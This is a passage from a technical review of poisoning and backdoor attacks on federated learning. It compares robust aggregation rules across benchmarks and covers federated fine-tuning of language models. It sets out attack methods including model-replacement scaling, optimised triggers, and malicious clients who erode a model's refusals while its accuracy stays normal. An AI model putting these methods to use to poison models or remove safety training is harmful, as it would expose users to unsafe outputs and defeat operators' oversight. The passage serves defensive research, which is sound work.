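Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that model poisoning is not a practical threat to cross-silo federations. An attacker would have to break into a bank or hospital with professionally maintained software and stay there throughout training. Most large data breaches are brief, and the intruders steal information without changing how the systems work. An institution that deliberately poisoned the model would break its contract and might face criminal charges.

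They therefore tested only poisoning by an institution's customers or patients, who supply it with bad data. In a simulation with 50 institutions, this had a negligible effect even with plain averaging, whether the malicious people were spread evenly or concentrated in a few institutions. The reason was that there was far more honest data than bad data.

Xie and colleagues agree that institutions are harder to attack than phones. But an insider, a badly calibrated scanner or a mistake in how an institution codes its labels can produce a harmful update without an outside attacker. The effect can be large, because one bad hospital among four is 25% of the clients. The argument that such failures are rare also doesn't show which rule would limit the damage.

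*Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* tests this on medical data divided by the hospital or region it came from. The datasets cover heart disease at four hospitals, breast cancer survival in six regions and skin lesions at six centres. Each institution takes a turn as the attacker. Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan need more than four participants to meet their conditions for tolerating one attacker, and Bulyan needs more than six. With four hospitals, a trimmed mean that drops one value from each end is the same as the median.

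Weighting hospitals by how much data they hold can also let one hospital determine the result. One skin centre has 53.4% of the training images. A weighted median is the value at which half the total weight has been counted, starting from the lowest value, so it always equals that centre's value. The other five centres had almost no influence on the model, and they lost at most 0.7 points on their own patients by leaving the federation. If the large centre turns malicious, its update becomes the result. A hospital could also gain influence by overstating how much data it has.

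When a large hospital attacks, the federation receives a bad update and also loses the hospital's good data. The study separates these two harms with a control run in which the hospital is absent. The table shows the results when the largest skin centre attacks. Scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, and losses are in points. The averages exclude the ALIE attack.

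| Rule | No attack | Lost through missing data | Lost through the attack itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average, unweighted | 49.6 | 10.6 | 8.5 |
| Plain average, weighted | 54.8 | 15.9 | 17.6 |
| Median, unweighted | 44.3 | 7.5 | 3.8 |
| Median, weighted | 48.9 | 11.4 | 25.1 |
| Trimmed mean, unweighted | 46.5 | 9.1 | 2.3 |
| Trimmed mean, weighted after trimming | 48.8 | 12.1 | 3.0 |
| Centered clipping, unweighted | 49.4 | 10.4 | 2.9 |
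| Centered clipping, weighted | 54.6 | 15.6 | 16.1 |

The unweighted robust rules stop most of the attack, but they can't replace the missing images. Without the control run, the unweighted median would seem to have lost 11 points to the attack instead of 4. The difference is greater on the heart data, where the median lost about 19 points when Cleveland, which has 41% of the patients, attacked, and just as much when Cleveland was absent.

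Averaged over all attackers, the robust rules reduced the loss from 8.8 points to between 1.5 and 2.9 on the cancer data, and from 9.4 to between 2.2 and 5.5 on the skin data. On the heart data, the unweighted robust rules ended at 64 to 65% accuracy, about the same as plain averaging. With four hospitals, there may be too little honest data left for the choice of rule to matter much.

The study recommends unweighted centered clipping, which barely reduced performance when there was no attack. The same rule ranked in the lower half for accuracy in FLPoison and did badly in Li and colleagues' 2023 comparison. It may have done better here because of tuning, since the study set the clipping limit separately for each dataset, starting from the typical distance between an honest update and the previous result. All the models are linear, and the skin images first pass through a fixed, pretrained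 network. Training a whole deep network could change the ranking.

An attacker might also create fake hospitals. In *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026) trained a model to predict deaths in hospital, using real patient records split among ten simulated hospitals. Krum, the median and the trimmed mean withstood a minority of fake hospitals. All three failed when half the participants were fake and had trained on real records with flipped labels. FoolsGold stopped fake hospitals that sent similar updates, but not ones that varied their updates.

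Tertulino and colleagues then admitted only hospitals with a digital credential from a trusted authority, such as a licensing board. This kept the model's performance at its attack-free level even when 60% of applicants were fake. The checks added about 1% to training time on a local test system. They did not stop genuine hospitals from flipping their own labels, but combining the checks with the median dealt with both problems. When the participants are institutions, identity checks are probably the better first defence, with a robust rule added to handle failures by genuine members.

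### What operators use, and what secure aggregation hides

Shejwalkar and colleagues wrote in 2021 that plain averaging was the only rule in practical use, citing systems from Google, Apple, IBM and the Chinese bank WeBank. Mozaffari and colleagues repeated this claim in 2024. This is second-hand evidence about deployed systems. The accuracy figures in both papers come from simulations on public data, because the datasets in real federations are proprietary. Neither these two groups nor Xie and colleagues observed an attack on a live federation. Plain averaging may still be in use because attacks are rare, or because operators rely on other protections or have not noticed the damage.

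Secure aggregation makes it harder to change the rule, because it hides individual updates from the server and reveals only their sum. Suppose two clients want to send 0.9 and 1.0, and they agree on a secret random number, 7. The first adds it and sends 7.9, and the second subtracts it and sends −6.0. Neither number reveals the client's update, but the sum is still 1.9. In a full system, each client shares secret numbers with many others, and further steps deal with clients that drop out.

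Secure aggregation should have little effect on accuracy because it does not change the sum. *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation* found roughly this when four medical centres trained a model to produce synthetic CT scans. The average error at the four centres and a fifth, external one ranged from 69 to 123 Hounsfield units, the scale for CT images. Secure aggregation changed it by at most 6 units. The study used secure aggregation to make it harder to tell whether a particular patient's data was in the training set.

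The same secrecy rules out most defences in this literature. If five clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and −20, the server learns only that the sum is −15.7. It cannot find the median, compare distances or identify the client that sent −20. Even norm bounding is difficult, since the server cannot measure each update and a malicious client will not shorten its own. Clients could use zero-knowledge proofs to show that their hidden updates are short enough, but the proofs add computation on every phone.

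Another option is to apply secure aggregation within small groups and a robust rule to the group averages, much like bucketing. Suppose a server divides 1,000 phones into 20 groups of 50. If 0.1% of phones are malicious, each group has a 4.9% chance of containing at least one, so on average about one group is affected, which a median can tolerate. If 5% are malicious, the chance rises to 92% and almost every group is affected, so the defence works only while attackers are rare. It also gives up some privacy, because the server learns more from 20 group averages than from a single sum over all 1,000 phones.

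## Benchmarks of backdoor attacks

Shejwalkar and colleagues' case for norm bounding does not extend to backdoors, which researchers test with different attacks and different scores.

### Why accuracy cannot reveal a backdoor

An operator normally tests a model on ordinary examples without the attacker's trigger, so a backdoor can work on every triggered input without changing the measured accuracy. Backdoors that need no added mark are nearly as hard to notice. If 30 of the 10,000 test pictures in CIFAR-10 showed green cars and the model called them all birds, accuracy would fall by at most 0.3 percentage points. The trigger can also be a physical object. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) cites earlier work outside federated learning in which wearing glasses or a scarf set off the backdoor.

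Measuring the attack success rate requires knowing the trigger. Researchers know it because they plant the backdoor themselves, but an operator may not. The rate also depends on which pictures are counted. If the attacker's target class is "bird", even a clean model will classify a triggered picture of a bird as a bird. With ten equally common classes, counting those pictures would give a success rate of about 10% without any backdoor, so *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) excludes them.

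That paper averages the success rate over the last 100 rounds of training. *BackFed* averages it over the last 30 rounds of the attack, and *BackDFL* (2026), a benchmark for federations without a server, takes the highest rate on any honest client's model. Different measures can give very different results. *BackFed* tests RLR (robust learning rate), a defence in which the server reverses a parameter's change if too few clients agree on its direction. With a fixed trigger on CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate under RLR averaged 11.3% over the last 30 rounds but reached 100% in the worst round.

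RLR shows why defences should also be scored on accuracy. With no attacker, a model trained under RLR was only 27.9% accurate, probably on CIFAR-10, compared with 74.8% for plain averaging.

### How the attacks differ

The benchmarks share several attacks with FLPoison, including a fixed trigger, the edge-case attack, and the distributed backdoor attack (DBA). The edge-case attack uses rare inputs, and DBA splits its trigger into pieces that the attacker later combines.

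Newer attacks compute the trigger from the shared model. In *A3FL* (2023), the attacker optimises the trigger to work even on a model trained to unlearn it. In IBA, the attacker trains a second network to generate the trigger.

Other methods change the update and can be combined with any of these triggers. In model replacement, the attacker first trains a backdoored model, w*, starting from the current model, w. If the server averages 30 clients of equal weight, the attacker sends

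30 × (w* − w)

Averaging divides the attacker's update by 30, so the shared model moves all the way to w*, apart from the honest clients' changes. Those changes are small late in training, so a single round can be enough. The drawback for the attacker is that the update is 30 times as long as it would otherwise be.

A backdoor usually fades after the attack stops, because honest clients' updates gradually overwrite it. Durable attacks such as Neurotoxin are designed to slow the fading.

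### The dispute over norm bounding, 2019 to 2020

Norm bounding is an obvious defence against such long updates. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) tested clipping updates and adding noise on word prediction, and found that settings strict enough to stop the backdoor also greatly reduced the model's accuracy on its main task.

In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) reached a more favourable conclusion. They used handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 clients in each round. The attacker wanted the model to read 7s written by certain people as 1s. The backdoor worked without a defence when 3.3% of clients were malicious, which put one attacker in every round. It became much less effective when fewer than 1% were malicious.

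Most honest updates had a length below 2. Bounding the length of updates at 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy, even though the attacker knew the bound and kept within it. At that bound, one attacker among 30 equal clients can move the model by at most 0.1 per round. A bound of 5 was too loose on its own, but adding a little Gaussian noise weakened the backdoor further.

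Honest clients in this experiment could hold correctly labelled 7s from the same writers, so their updates kept correcting the backdoor. Sun and colleagues considered this setup more realistic than earlier tests. They also warned that an attacker might find a better update within the bound, or a better strategy over several rounds.

*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) repeated the experiment and extended it to text. It confirmed that a bound of 5 with noise worked on the digits, cutting the backdoor's accuracy to 16%. On Reddit comments, however, a bound of 10 left three backdoors working 60 to 70% of the time. On a collection of tweets, a bound of 15 with noise left the backdoor's accuracy at about 35%.

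*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020), subtitled *Yes, You Really Can Backdoor Federated Learning* in reply to Sun and colleagues, introduced the edge-case attack. In one example, the attacker labels pictures of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. Few honest clients have such pictures, so their data does little to correct the error. The attacker can also keep the malicious model close to the shared one during training, so that its update is not unusually long.

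The paper also proved that, in general, a model that resists backdoors must resist adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that fool a model nobody has poisoned. Making models resist those was an unsolved problem, so the proof gave a reason for pessimism about defending against backdoors.

### Inconsistent tests and faulty code

The dispute was hard to settle because researchers tested attacks under different conditions. *BackFed*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, found severe inconsistencies between studies and many unrealistic assumptions about the attacker. DBA's original experiments, for example, had all the attackers take part in the same rounds, which an attacker could not arrange if the server picked clients at random.

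*Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026) found similar gaps in fifteen papers from 2021 to 2025 that used DBA to test attacks or defences. Four did not report how many clients ran the attack. Eight did not specify whether those clients took part in every round or only when the server happened to pick them, and only one reported whether the malicious updates were scaled up.

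*BackFed* also found errors in the official code for several attacks that had inflated their published results. If a program let an optimised trigger use colour values outside the range of a real picture, for example, the attack might score well with images that no camera could produce.

Errors can also affect tests of defences. Lian and colleagues found that their first program passed batch-normalisation statistics through the defences, which broke every CIFAR-10 run that used a defence. They corrected the program and repeated the runs. *BackFed* acknowledges that its versions of the attacks and defences may contain mistakes.

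### What held up in *BackFed*

*BackFed* starts every attack and defence from the same trained model. For CIFAR-10, this is a ResNet-18 network that 100 clients have trained for 2,000 rounds without attackers, reaching 74% accuracy. The attack then runs for about 300 rounds, typically with 10% of clients malicious. The data are non-IID, with an alpha of 0.5. In the main test, malicious clients take part only when the server picks them at random.

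The table gives attack success rates, in percent, on CIFAR-10. The last column shows a separate test in which the attacker scales up a fixed-trigger backdoor and attacks in only one round.

| Defence | Fixed trigger | Split trigger | Rare inputs | A3FL | IBA | Scaled, one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 58.2 | 37.8 | 46.6 | 96.9 | 100 | 99.4 |
| Norm bounding | 48.9 | 9.5 | 46.8 | 90.0 | 100 | 0.0 |
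| Median | 59.5 | 16.2 | 50.7 | 98.9 | 100 | 49.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6 | 42.3 | 57.3 | 100 | 100 | 0.8 |
| Geometric median (RFA) | 81.0 | 61.6 | 54.0 | 99.4 | 100 | 23.3 |
| FoolsGold | 86.5 | 22.6 | 14.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Krum | 5.1 | 1.8 | 32.5 | 31.9 | 100 | 75.8 |
| Multi-Krum | 12.2 | 3.4 | 35.4 | 60.5 | 100 | not listed |
| FLAME | 84.2 | 49.6 | 58.0 | 99.6 | 100 | not listed |
| DeepSight | 68.2 | 24.3 | 49.7 | 96.9 | 100 | not listed |
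| RLR | 11.3 | 23.4 | 2.8 | 64.5 | 60.8 | 0.0 |

Krum and Multi-Krum did best against fixed and split triggers while keeping reasonable accuracy. Multi-Krum had an unrealistic advantage, because *BackFed* gave the server the exact number of malicious updates in each round. Krum failed against the scaled attack on CIFAR-10. According to *BackFed*, this was because the scaled malicious updates were closer to each other than the honest ones were, so Krum selected one of them.

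No defence reliably stopped the optimised triggers. Poisoning doesn't account for all of IBA's 100% success rate, though, because an optimised trigger fooled the CIFAR-10 model up to 60% of the time before any poisoning. Much of that success comes from the trigger acting as an adversarial example, which an aggregation rule can't filter out because it needs no malicious update. Benchmarks should therefore also report how often the trigger works on an unpoisoned model.

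The results varied considerably by dataset. On FEMNIST, the fixed trigger succeeded 0.2% of the time under Krum and 26.4% under the median, but 99.4% under the geometric median. Rare inputs succeeded at least 88% of the time under every rule compared except RLR. Their success rate was 96.5% under Krum, slightly higher than the 91.6% under plain averaging.

Backdoors with higher success rates sometimes faded sooner. With a fixed trigger on CIFAR-10, the success rate was higher under the trimmed mean than under plain averaging, but it stayed above 50% for only 20 rounds after the attack stopped, compared with 263 rounds under plain averaging. An operator who trains for a long time after an attack might therefore prefer the trimmed mean, but one who releases the model immediately would not.

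Attacks designed for durability gave mixed results. The success of two of them, Neurotoxin and Chameleon, depended on whether the malicious clients shared the same training data. With different data, the clients' updates pointed in different directions, and honest training overwrote them more easily.

A higher server learning rate made the backdoor take hold faster but also disappear faster afterwards, and *BackFed* recommends a value between 0.4 and 0.6. It also found that most attacks need so much extra computation on the client that a server could block them by setting a deadline for updates, though this would not stop an attacker with faster hardware.

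### Splitting the trigger or adding attackers

"DBA: Distributed Backdoor Attacks against Federated Learning" reported that four attackers, each using part of the trigger, were more effective than one attacker using the whole trigger. But four attackers also send more poisoned updates, so this comparison can't show whether splitting the trigger made the difference. Lian and colleagues examined 19 studies of distributed backdoors and found none that compared a split trigger with a whole trigger used by the same number of attackers.

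They therefore ran 875 simulations, most of them built around three cases:

- one attacker uses the whole trigger;
- four attackers each use the whole trigger;
- four attackers each use one of its four pieces.

Comparing the first two cases shows the effect of adding attackers, and comparing the last two shows the effect of splitting the trigger. In the main experiment, the server picks 10 of 100 clients in each round for 200 rounds, so one attacker sends about 20 malicious updates and four send about 80 in total. Only honest clients take part in the next 100 rounds.

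Adding attackers raised the success rate in every run of every setting, by 7.5 to 83.4 points on average. With equal tuning, splitting the trigger changed the success rate by −16.5 to +18.5 points. The reported advantage of DBA therefore comes mainly from having more attackers.

Lian and colleagues also reproduced a version of DBA's experiment with scaled updates. After 100 honest rounds, the split trigger's success rate was 8.5 points higher than that of a single attacker who had attacked once, as DBA's inventors would have predicted. But the success rate of four attackers with the whole trigger was 22.8 points higher than that of the same single attacker. One attacker who attacked four times came within 6.1 points of the four attackers with the whole trigger.

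*BackFed*'s results support the same conclusion. With equal shares of malicious clients, the split trigger did worse than the fixed one on both CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST. On FEMNIST, it succeeded 0.2% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the fixed trigger.

Splitting can still help if the pieces are far apart. DBA places its four small bars close together. With that layout on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18, the split trigger was 9.6 points behind the whole one after 100 honest rounds. When Lian and colleagues moved the bars to the four corners of the picture, the split trigger was 16.6 points ahead. They found the same reversal with a second network and on traffic signs. Moving the bars changes both their spacing and their position, so it isn't clear which one matters.

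Uneven tuning could have produced a misleading result here as well. On small networks for MNIST and Fashion MNIST, the split trigger at first did up to 56 points worse than the whole trigger. Lian and colleagues had chosen the length of malicious training to suit the whole trigger, and the gap disappeared when they tuned both equally.

In the experiment, no model trained under a split attack needed all four pieces of the trigger. In models that had learned from separate pieces, the best single piece typically worked 86% as well as the full trigger, compared with 19% in models that had learned the whole trigger. A defence could therefore disable the full trigger and leave a piece working. None of the fifteen papers that used DBA checked for this, but it did not happen with the three repair methods Lian and colleagues tried.

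These findings come from tests with small patches on images, with five runs per setting. The corner layouts and several other tests were added after the main results were known, so their results need confirmation more than the effect of adding attackers does.

### Which side of the dispute the newer tests support

The newer results mostly support *Attack of the Tails*. Norm bounding stops the scaled one-round attack, reducing its success in *BackFed* to 0.0% on CIFAR-10 and 0.5% on handwritten characters. It does little against an attacker who sends updates of ordinary length over many rounds. It gave no protection against rare inputs, with success rates of 46.8% on CIFAR-10 and 93.8% on FEMNIST, both slightly higher than under plain averaging.

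Adding noise to clipping helps on easy tasks. Lian and colleagues tested the combination against four attackers using the whole trigger, and the attack's success rate was 0.4% on MNIST, 66.2% on Fashion MNIST and 71.5% on CIFAR-10. In their test 4% of the clients were malicious, close to the 3.3% in Sun and colleagues' experiment, so the share of attackers probably does not explain why norm bounding looked so much better in 2019. More likely reasons are that the 2019 experiment used handwritten digits and that its honest clients could correct the backdoor.

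More noise can weaken the backdoor further, at a price. *PVBRF-ID* (2026) tested this on a system that detects intrusions in oil companies' computer networks. Clipping or noise alone left a plain backdoor working 99% of the time. Combining them, and also clipping the total update, gave these results:

| Noise level | Attack success | F1 score on ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41.1% | 0.689 |
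| 1 | 15.0% | 0.680 |
| 2 | 9.1% | 0.615 |

The F1 score, which combines missed intrusions and false alarms, was 0.708 without the defence. The middle setting looks like a reasonable compromise, but it would still let one in seven triggered intrusions pass as normal traffic.

Sun and colleagues also found that backdoors weaken when attackers are rare, and this finding still stands. Neither *BackFed* nor Lian and colleagues tested a share of malicious clients close to the 0.01 to 0.1% that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for a large federation of phones.

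### Whether defences against untargeted attacks also stop backdoors

A defence's performance against untargeted attacks is a poor predictor of how well it stops backdoors, probably because backdoor updates can closely resemble honest ones. The median and the trimmed mean protected accuracy well in several earlier comparisons on IID data, but neither beat plain averaging against a fixed trigger on CIFAR-10 in *BackFed*. Krum often damages accuracy, yet it was among the best defences against simple backdoors in both *BackFed* and FLPoison.

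Trusted data does not fully solve this problem. The filter in *PVBRF-ID* compares updates with a reference, but the backdoor still succeeded 100% of the time because the malicious updates were short and agreed well with it. FLTrust did better in Lian and colleagues' tests, holding a whole-trigger backdoor on CIFAR-10 to a 20.6% success rate, though it accepted 64% of the malicious updates. Multi-Krum held the same backdoor to 9.4%.

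Even defences built for backdoors perform inconsistently. FLAME limited the backdoor's success rate to 27.7% in that experiment and had one of the better averages in FLPoison. In *BackFed*, however, it caught only 11.5% of the malicious updates, and the fixed trigger succeeded 84.2% of the time. FLAME's clustering step is sensitive to its settings, which may explain part of the difference.

Results can also vary between runs of the same experiment. In ten runs of the intrusion-detection test, the trimmed mean held the backdoor's success rate to about 5% on average, far better than in *BackFed*. Multi-Krum averaged 40%, but the backdoor succeeded every time in five of the runs and almost never in the other five. A single run of Multi-Krum could therefore have shown either almost complete protection or none.

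## Federated fine-tuning of language models

Most of the tests so far train a small image classifier. In federated fine-tuning, clients start from a language model already trained on a large amount of text and adapt it to their own questions, documents or instructions. They usually send the server a small add-on, called an adapter, instead of a change to every parameter. An attacker can also do a different kind of harm, because a language model can keep answering medical questions correctly while it starts to comply with dangerous requests. A test of medical accuracy would not reveal this.

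### Averaging adapters

The most common adapter is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights alone. If one layer of the model uses a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

new W = W + c × B A

B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and c is a fixed scaling factor. The rank, r, is small. Clients train and send only A and B. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, each client sends 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

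The server can average the factors A and B separately, or it can average the products BA, and the results differ. Suppose A and B are single numbers. One client sends B = 1 and A = 3, and another sends B = 3 and A = 1, so both want to change the weight by 3. Averaging the factors gives B = 2 and A = 2, and the weight changes by 4. If the second client instead sends −1 and −3, its product is still 3, but both average factors are zero and the change disappears. For K clients of equal weight,

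average of products = (average B)(average A) + (1/K) × Σₖ (Bₖ − average B)(Aₖ − average A)

The last term is the error from averaging the factors. It stays small if clients start each round from the same factors and change them only a little. It can grow when clients take many local steps on dissimilar data, so non-IID data can distort the result even when nobody attacks. Averaging the products avoids this error, but the average of ten rank-8 products can have rank up to 80, and the server cannot then write it exactly as one pair of rank-8 factors.

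A robust rule such as Krum can misjudge the distance between clients if it compares the factors of their adapters rather than the products of those factors. The pairs (1, 3) and (−1, −3) are far apart but have the same product, so Krum could treat two clients that agree completely as distant from each other. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing*, compare clients by their products but then average the factors, so the change the server applies is not an average of the changes it checked. Two papers that both test "Krum" on adapters may therefore be testing different rules.

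### Lost accuracy in text classification

The experiments most similar to the image benchmarks train a language model to classify texts. In *Byzantine-Resilient Zero-Order Optimization for Communication-Efficient Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, Egger, Bakshi and Bitar (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, with 12 clients, 3 of them malicious, and an alpha of 1.

In CYBER-0, the server and clients use a shared seed to generate the same random direction. Each client measures the difference in its error between a small step forwards and a small step backwards along that direction, and sends this single number instead of gradients or adapters. The server takes the trimmed mean of the 12 numbers. The server and clients then all move the model along the direction by the corresponding amount. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

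| Task | No attack | ALIE | IPM | Sign flipping | Attack tailored to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (is a review positive?) | 92.9 | 93.3 | 91.7 | 91.6 | 92.1 |
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 84.3 | 80.8 | 78.4 | 76.1 | 80.0 |
| TREC (what is a question about?) | 94.7 | 93.3 | 91.7 | 87.7 | 92.2 |

The worst attack lowered accuracy by about 1 point on SST-2, 8 on SNLI and 7 on TREC. Egger and colleagues describe IPM as the most challenging attack, but sign flipping did at least as much damage on every task. The scores are the best accuracy in each run, so they would not show a later decline.

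Each client sends only one number, its position on a line that all clients share, so a malicious client cannot hide a huge error in one parameter among millions. The trimmed mean then keeps the result within the range of the honest clients' numbers. The main fine-tuning results include no run with plain averaging, so the trimmed mean's contribution is unclear. A test on MNIST suggests that the compressed updates also help. With 10 malicious clients among 40, the trimmed mean's accuracy under the worst attack was 69.9% with CYBER-0 and 41.7% with ordinary gradients.

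*Graph Representation Learning Augmented Model Manipulation on Federated Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who tries to make malicious adapters look ordinary. The attacker can see some honest updates, uses a neural network to learn how their parameters vary together, and builds malicious updates at a normal distance and angle from the others. With five honest and two malicious clients, accuracy at sorting AG News stories into four topics fell by about 10 points for DistilBERT (67 million parameters), 26 for Pythia (160 million) and 6 for Qwen2.5 (500 million).

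The effect of adapter size was inconsistent. On Yahoo! Answers, which has ten topics, DistilBERT's accuracy under attack was 63.3% with a small adapter and 52.6% when clients trained every parameter. Qwen2.5's accuracy instead rose with adapter size, from 53.9% at rank 8 to 60.2% at rank 256. The study reports accuracy without an attack only for the smallest adapters, so some of these differences may not be due to the attack.

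Cai and colleagues argue that defences based on distance or similarity would miss their attack, because the malicious updates' distances and angles overlap with those of honest ones. They report these measurements rather than the model's accuracy under particular robust rules, and the two can lead to different conclusions. For example, they count ALIE's updates as easy to detect because they were unusually close to the average, but Krum tends to select such updates.

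Li, Cai and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, did compare rules, again with five honest and two malicious clients. Their own defence, HMP-GAE, links each update to its nearest neighbours to form overlapping groups. The server trains a small neural network to reconstruct these groups, and gives less weight to clients whose links the network reconstructs poorly or whose position has shifted since the previous round. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over 50 rounds.

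| Rule | AG News, Qwen-2.5 | AG News, Llama-3.2 | Yahoo! Answers, Qwen-2.5 | Yahoo! Answers, Llama-3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 85.7 | 89.2 | 54.1 | 62.5 |
| FLTrust | 87.5 | 90.2 | 56.5 | 64.6 |
| FoolsGold | 88.0 | 89.6 | 60.4 | 65.5 |
| HMP-GAE | 89.0 | 91.4 | 61.1 | 66.5 |

HMP-GAE leads the next best rule by 0.7 to 1.2 points. The published tables have no error bars, no results for plain averaging and no run without an attack, so it is hard to judge how much this lead matters or how much damage the attack did. FoolsGold beats FLTrust on AG News with one model and loses to it with the other.

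The ranking of the defences also depends on the metric. On Yahoo! Answers, FoolsGold is the most accurate of the three older rules, but it has the worst perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts the words of a text. Accuracy can also hide filtering mistakes. On AG News, FoolsGold gave one honest client almost no weight for most of the training. Losing a fifth of the honest clients' contributions hardly affects accuracy on an easy four-topic task, but it could matter if that client held rare data.

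### Unsafe answers at normal accuracy

Developers usually train a language model to refuse harmful requests before they release it. Fine-tuning can undo this training. In a federation, a malicious client can do so just by training normally on examples in which the model complies with such requests, which is a form of data poisoning. Two studies from 2024 measured the effect.

In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) used LoRA adapters to instruction-tune the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, meaning they trained it on pairs of instructions and responses. Seven of the ten clients held ordinary conversations, and three held harmful requests with harmful answers. The server picked three clients in each of 100 rounds.

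The table shows one of the four data combinations. The first two columns give the percentage of harmful test requests that the model handled safely. The first is based on a search for standard refusal phrases, and the second on the verdicts of a separate language model trained to judge safety. Helpfulness is a score out of ten on ordinary questions.

| Server's method | Safe, by phrase search | Safe, by judging model | Helpfulness |
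|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average, no attack | 82.9 | 66.2 | 4.19 |
| Plain average | 49.8 | 26.0 | 4.14 |
| Median | 48.7 | 23.9 | 3.88 |
| Trimmed mean | 46.0 | 26.4 | 4.20 |
| Krum | 55.4 | 27.9 | 4.16 |
| DnC | 56.0 | 25.4 | 4.00 |
| FoolsGold | 46.9 | 25.0 | 3.95 |

The attack cut safety by 33 to 40 points but helpfulness by only 0.05. None of these rules came close to restoring safety. According to the abstract, the largest improvement from existing defences was 4 points, but the tables contain larger ones. With different data, DnC raised the phrase-search score from 30.6% to 45.6%, compared with 79.0% for the model without an attack.

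Ye and colleagues suggest that honest and malicious updates are hard to tell apart because both teach the model to answer in detail instead of refusing. In another test, with six honest and four malicious clients, the updates did not form separate groups when compared by the angles between them.

The design also made the task unusually hard for robust rules. The server picked three of ten clients each round, and three of the ten were malicious, so attackers would be expected to have a majority in 18% of rounds, or about 18 rounds of this experiment. Krum needs at least five updates to tolerate one attacker, but it received only three per round. The results show that safety can collapse while the model remains helpful, but they are weaker evidence that the rules themselves cannot work.

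In *PEFT-as-an-Attack! Jailbreaking Language Models during Federated Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024), Li, Ngai and colleagues avoided this problem by having every client take part in every round. They come from the group that developed *Blades* and used it to run the tests. Twelve honest and three malicious clients trained LoRA adapters for Phi-3.5-Mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, for 20 rounds. The honest clients held medical exam questions, maths problems, or half of each. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests in one test set that received a harmful answer. This was 1.3% before fine-tuning.

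| Rule | All honest clients medical | All honest clients maths | Six medical, six maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 83.5 | 49.5 | 77.5 |
| Median | 84.5 | 40.5 | 80.0 |
| Geometric median | 83.5 | 46.5 | 76.0 |
| DnC | 1.0 | 85.5 | 82.5 |
| ClippedClustering | 0.0 | 3.0 | 81.0 |

A robust rule can stop this attack when honest clients hold similar data. ClippedClustering kept harmful answers at or below 3% in both single-subject federations, which also shows that honest and malicious adapters can sometimes be distinguished. Every rule failed when there were two subjects.

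ClippedClustering may have failed because it keeps only the larger of its two groups. For example, if the three malicious clients join the six medical clients, they form a group of nine, and the server discards the six maths clients. This raises the malicious share of the updates from a fifth to a third. But the final model improved on both subjects, so the server cannot have discarded the same one in every round.

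DnC's result on maths is harder to explain, because it was 36 points worse than having no defence. DnC may have removed honest clients, but removing three would raise the malicious share only from 20% to 25%, which seems too small a change to account for the gap.

Accuracy on the intended task did not reveal the harmful behaviour. In the medical federation, the model answered 64.5% of medical questions correctly under plain averaging, where it also complied with most harmful requests, and 63.7% under ClippedClustering, where it complied with none. An operator might have noticed the problem by testing skills that the clients were not training. After fine-tuning on maths, the model's medical accuracy fell from 56.9% to 26.2% under plain averaging, but only to 53.0% under ClippedClustering.

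Li and colleagues also compared types of adapter on four models. With LoRA, the share of harmful answers passed 70% by round 20 in most cases. Two methods that train less than 0.01% of the parameters typically reached 40 to 60%, but with them the models also learned less about medicine and sometimes got worse at it.

### Repairing the model afterwards

A server that cannot identify the malicious clients can still retrain the finished model to refuse harmful requests. Ye and colleagues did this with 1,000 examples, a mixture of harmful requests with refusals and ordinary questions with helpful answers. When a separate language model wrote the examples, the judging model rated 84.2% of the retrained model's responses safe, compared with 66.2% without an attack. The phrase search gave 77.3%, compared with 82.9% without an attack. The retraining therefore fully restored safety according to the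 judging model but not according to the phrase search. Helpfulness was 4.23, about the same as before.

Results depended on where the examples came from. With examples from an existing dataset, the judging model rated only 44.2% of responses safe. When the damaged model wrote its own examples, the share was 72.9%, but helpfulness fell to 3.73. Using a separate model to write the examples also worked in federations of 50 and 100 clients with the same share of malicious clients, where the judging model rated 81 to 82% of responses safe.

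Li and colleagues found that repairing a model reduced its other abilities more than Ye and colleagues found. In their test, malicious clients took part only at the start of a 14-round run, and harmful answers rose to as much as 57% on one test set and 65% on another. The rate hardly changed after those clients left, whereas the image backdoors in *BackFed* faded during honest training. In the last few rounds, clients that held only safety examples brought the rate below 10%, but one Llama 3.2 model lost up to 3 points of medical accuracy and 20 points on maths. The repair data contained no ordinary questions, which probably explains much of the difference from Ye and colleagues' result, although a general helpfulness score could also miss a loss in maths.

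This kind of repair suits attacks that make the model unsafe in general. It may not remove a backdoor, because the server's operator does not know the trigger and so cannot include it in the examples.

### Poison scattered among honest clients

Both safety studies assume that the bad data belongs to a few malicious clients. But organisations that fine-tune language models often collect text from users, crowdworkers or other companies. An outsider who adds poisoned examples to these sources can contaminate the data of many or even all clients, even though every client is honest.

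A simple case shows why this defeats a robust rule. Suppose training on clean examples would leave some parameter unchanged, training on poisoned examples would change it by 10, and 10% of the data in a federation of 20 clients is poisoned.

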